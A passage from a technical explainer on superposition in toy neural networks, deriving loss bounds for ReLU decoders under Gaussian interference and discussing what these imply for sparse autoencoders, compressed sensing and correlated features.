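Any choice of a and b gives an upper bound on the best loss. Take a = 1 and b = −σ√(2 log(1/p)), with natural logarithms. The expected squared error of an inactive output is at most (σ²/2)·exp(−b²/2σ²), which is σ²p/2 for this bias. For an active output it is at most σ² + b², and this counts only with probability p. Adding the two and using σ² < p/(3r) gives

L < (p²/r)(1/2 + (2/3) log(1/p))

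Cowsik and colleagues reach the same order, (p²/r)·log(1/p), with a longer derivation. They give the bias only up to a constant, as σ√log(1/p). The constant matters because without the factor of 2 under the root, the bound on the inactive outputs would be of order σ²√p, much larger than the other terms in the sum.

Most of this bound comes from b², the error that the bias causes in active features. Increasing a removes much of this error. If a = 1 + δ and there is no interference, an active feature of value u has an error of δu − |b|. The mean square of this error is smallest at δ = 1.5|b|, where it equals b²/4. The 512-feature network described earlier had a bias of −0.18, which gives a predicted diagonal of 1.27, and the trained value was 1.29.

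With a chosen in this way, the leading term falls to a quarter of its size. The asymptotic formula that Guo and colleagues derived for the ReLU network becomes, for feature values between 0 and 1,

L ≈ (p²/6r) log(1/p)

The logarithm is therefore in the ReLU network's loss itself, not only in the bound. It appears because active features differ in value. If they all had the same value, increasing *a* could cancel the bias exactly.

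Trained networks follow these laws fairly well. In networks with 10,000 features, Guo and colleagues found that the loss grew roughly as p² and fell roughly as 1/r once the hidden layer was wide enough. The loss was slightly below the Gaussian prediction, which they attribute to finite size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar dependence on width for 10,240 features of unequal frequency. In strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of the width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different frequency distributions.

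### Storing only some of the features

Between the two regimes, treating all features alike is not the best strategy. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, with 50 features active on average, the features in narrow networks split into two groups, although they were all alike. One group was stored, with vectors of length around 1, while the other had vectors of length close to 0. As the width increased, the share of features stored rose continuously until it reached 1.

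The reason is that each stored feature adds interference to all the others. Suppose that the network stores a fraction f of the features. The interference variance then shrinks by the same factor, so the loss per feature is about

f²·(p²/6r) log(1/p) + (1 − f)·p/3

The loss is smallest at f = r/(p log(1/p)), as long as this is below 1. Its value there is p/3 − r/(6 log(1/p)), which falls linearly with r. All features are stored once r reaches p log(1/p), where the loss is p/6, half its value at r = 0. For p = 0.01 this happens at r ≈ 0.046. These are leading-order estimates that require log(1/p) to be large, so the numbers are rough.

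Such a split breaks the statistical permutation symmetry, because the diagonal entries of W are no longer all equal. Cowsik and colleagues saw the diagonal entries converge over their whole grid of p and r. Either the grid did not include ratios this small, or training did not find a better solution at those ratios.

### A floor for any decoder that reads outputs separately

To find how much of the remaining loss is due to the ReLU, Cowsik and colleagues consider a decoder that knows exactly which features are active, which no real decoder could know. Inactive outputs then add nothing to the loss, but the decoder must still estimate u for each active feature from the sum y = u + ν.

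The best estimate is the average of u given y, and its expected squared error is the variance of u given y. Since u is uniform, this conditional distribution is a Gaussian centred at y with variance σ², cut off at 0 and 1. When σ is small, most values of y lie far enough from both ends that the cut-off hardly matters, and the variance is close to σ². The loss per feature is therefore at least about

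pσ² ≈ p²/(3r)

No function applied to each output separately can do better, and neither can a rule that only selects which outputs to keep.

The ReLU formula exceeds this floor by a factor of (1/2) log(1/p), which grows without limit as features become rarer. A different function can remove this factor by outputting y when y is above a threshold slightly larger than σ√(2 log(1/p)), and zero otherwise. False alarms are then rare enough to ignore, and active features above the threshold keep their full value. The active features it misses are weak and add little to the loss if σ is small enough. Cowsik and colleagues write in their abstract that a better activation function can improve performance by at most a constant factor. As they say in the body of the paper, this is true only up to logarithms.

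For p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, σ is 0.17. The best linear network has a loss of 0.0030, compared with 0.0033 for always outputting the mean. Minimising the Gaussian loss numerically gives 0.0010 for the ReLU network, about a third of the linear loss. The upper bound above is not useful here because it is 0.0036, which is higher than the loss from always outputting the mean. The next table compares four decoders at r = 0.1, with each loss as a percentage of the loss from always outputting the mean.

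| Decoder | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear network | 90% | 90% |
| ReLU with the best a and b | 30% | 0.41% |
| Best possible function of x + ν | 27% | 0.15% |
| Same, but told which features are active | 6% | 0.09% |

The drop becomes steep in the second column, where a ReLU network with a tenth as many dimensions as features removes over 99% of the loss. A linear network of the same size removes 10%. But at p = 0.0001, the network would need something like a million features for the interference to be Gaussian.

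### What this implies for sparse autoencoders

Cowsik and colleagues draw a practical conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract features from language models. A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to map one layer's activations to a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. The encoder usually consists of a matrix, a bias and a ReLU, so it has the same form as the toy model's decoder. Both are used to separate features that share dimensions.

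Several variants change the activation function. Gating computes whether a feature is active separately from how large it is. Top-k selection keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Cowsik and colleagues argue that such changes cannot fix the basic problem, because most of the error comes from estimating the features' values, not from identifying which features are present. As support, they cite published comparisons in which the errors of different architectures scale similarly and differ mainly by a constant.

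The table supports the conclusion better than the reason for it. At p = 0.01, the ideal function's loss is only 11% below the ReLU's, so there is little to gain. Yet knowing which features are active would remove about three quarters of the remaining loss. The best ReLU network at this p subtracts 0.39 from each sum before rescaling, so it outputs zero for an active feature of 0.3 unless interference raises the sum enough. Most of the error comes from not knowing which features are active, and the activation function can't fix this because a weak feature and interference can produce the same sum. At p = 0.0001, uncertainty about the values of active features does account for more than half of the ideal function's loss, but a better function would also help more there, reducing the loss by a factor of 2.7.

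Top-k selection is no exception, because in a large network it amounts to applying a fixed threshold. The number of active features is nearly the same for every input, so the k-th largest output hardly varies.

### What a decoder could do with all the hidden numbers

The floor comes from reading each output separately, not from any loss of information in the hidden layer. With 10,000 features, 1,000 hidden numbers and 100 active features, as at p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, a decoder given the list of active features would have 1,000 linear equations for 100 unknowns. It could generally solve these exactly.

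Compressed sensing achieves this without knowing the active features in advance. The decoder looks for the vector whose entries have the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed hidden numbers. If the original vector x has k non-zero entries out of n_s, then on the order of k log(n_s/k) hidden numbers are enough to recover it exactly.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k² for linear decoding to keep every output's error below a fixed size on every input with at most k active features. They also proved that, when features are either on or off, adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't change this growth rate.

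In the toy model, by contrast, all features fit once n_d is about k log(n_s/k), as in compressed sensing. The results differ because they use different criteria for success. Garg and colleagues allow for the worst input, in which all k contributions to an output have the same sign and add up to about k/√n_d. For a typical input, the contributions partly cancel and the total is about √(k/n_d), which stays small as long as n_d is well above k. The toy network minimises the average squared error, so only typical inputs matter much. But its error shrinks gradually as n_d increases, whereas exact recovery in compressed sensing sets in suddenly.

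*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares the two kinds of decoder experimentally. Its iterative method solved a separate optimisation problem for each input, and recovery became nearly perfect once the compression ratio r exceeded about 2p log(1/p), which is 0.092 for p = 0.01. An iterative decoder might therefore recover everything at r = 0.1, where the best separate readout still has 27% of the original loss. The scores of sparse autoencoders for agreement with the true features levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5, however many dimensions the autoencoders had.

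The activation function was not the only cause of the gap. Replacing the autoencoder's first map with the iterative method, while keeping the feature directions the autoencoder had learned, did not close it. The iterative method did best when it also learned its own directions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves, without assuming Gaussian interference, that a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity must leave some error even on problems that compressed sensing can solve. This is consistent with the toy model.

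Cowsik and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders need a more complex architecture when the exact values matter, for instance when someone inserts one into a language model and wants the model's outputs to stay the same. The obvious objection is that a more complex architecture would take more compute. Researchers now extract tens of millions of features, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) treats it as an open question which sparse coding algorithms can handle that many.

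### How far the argument carries over

In the toy model, the encoder and decoder are trained together, with the true features as targets. A sparse autoencoder is instead trained to reconstruct the activations of an already trained network, without access to the true features.

This affects the two bounds differently. The minimum for σ follows from the rank of W alone, so it applies to any way of storing and reading the features. If features are independent and interference is Gaussian, the lower bound of p²/(3r) also holds for a sparse autoencoder. The upper bound may not hold, because the language model may store its features less evenly and the autoencoder may read them along the wrong directions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, found theoretically that standard sparse autoencoders recover the true features only when these are extremely sparse. Otherwise,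 some features shrink or vanish. They propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to dimensions that mix several features.

Gaussian interference is an assumption, and the antipodal pairs in the previous section show that a network can do better when its interference is not Gaussian. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove their bounds for power functions without this assumption. Their upper and lower bounds agree, up to constants, only when p is at most n_d^(−m), where m is the power. For a cubic function and 100 hidden dimensions, p must be at most one in a million.

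They also proved a limit that holds for every p. If the feature values have a sufficiently well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, n_d hidden numbers can reduce the total loss by at most a constant times n_d. The proof considers only how much information the hidden numbers carry about the input, so it covers any decoder. They suspected that this limit might be loose and named finding the correct order as their main open problem. The ReLU results suggest that the limit may be nearly tight, but they don't settle the question because the inputs are different. When a ReLU network stores only some features, the total reduction is about n_d/(6 log(1/p)), which is smaller than order n_d only by a logarithmic factor.

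Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. The floor holds only if interference carries no information about the feature it disturbs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues tested what happens when it does. They trained an autoencoder of the same form, with tied weights, on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. These were the most frequent words in a collection of articles, excluding common function words.

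For example, the network reconstructed the word "Beatles" badly when it was the only active word. In 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better than that, because interference from related words, such as the band members' surnames, raised the output. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

How often this matters depends on the word and the network. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Useful interference was more common in networks that were narrow or trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering noise requires a vector of length about 1 for every stored feature, but exploiting correlations can work with much shorter vectors. Prieto and colleagues don't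 yet have a formula for when each mechanism dominates, so we don't know how far correlations lower the minimum loss in a real language model.

### Computing with noisy features

If a single layer always reads features with some error, it is unclear how a deep network keeps errors from accumulating across layers. Cowsik and colleagues suggest four possibilities. The network might compute on mixed features without separating them first, use several layers to separate them, perform only simple computations, or actively correct errors.

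Small networks can at least learn to share neurons between computations. One example is a network with a single hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons that has to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse inputs. When trained on the squared error, it handles half of the inputs well and ignores the others. Training it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, leads it to handle all 100 about equally well. It then assigns each input a group of five to seven neurons, and the groups overlap.

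As with the Persian rug, the exact weights matter little. Given the groups, three numbers are enough to describe most of the network: one weight for neurons inside a group, one for those outside, and an overall scale for the output. A network rebuilt from these has a loss 13% above the trained one's, and a version with groups designed by hand comes equally close. However, the inputs are cleanly separated, and interference arises only in the hidden layer. The experiment therefore does not show whether a network can keep computing accurately when its inputs are already noisy, as they would be in the second layer of a deep network.
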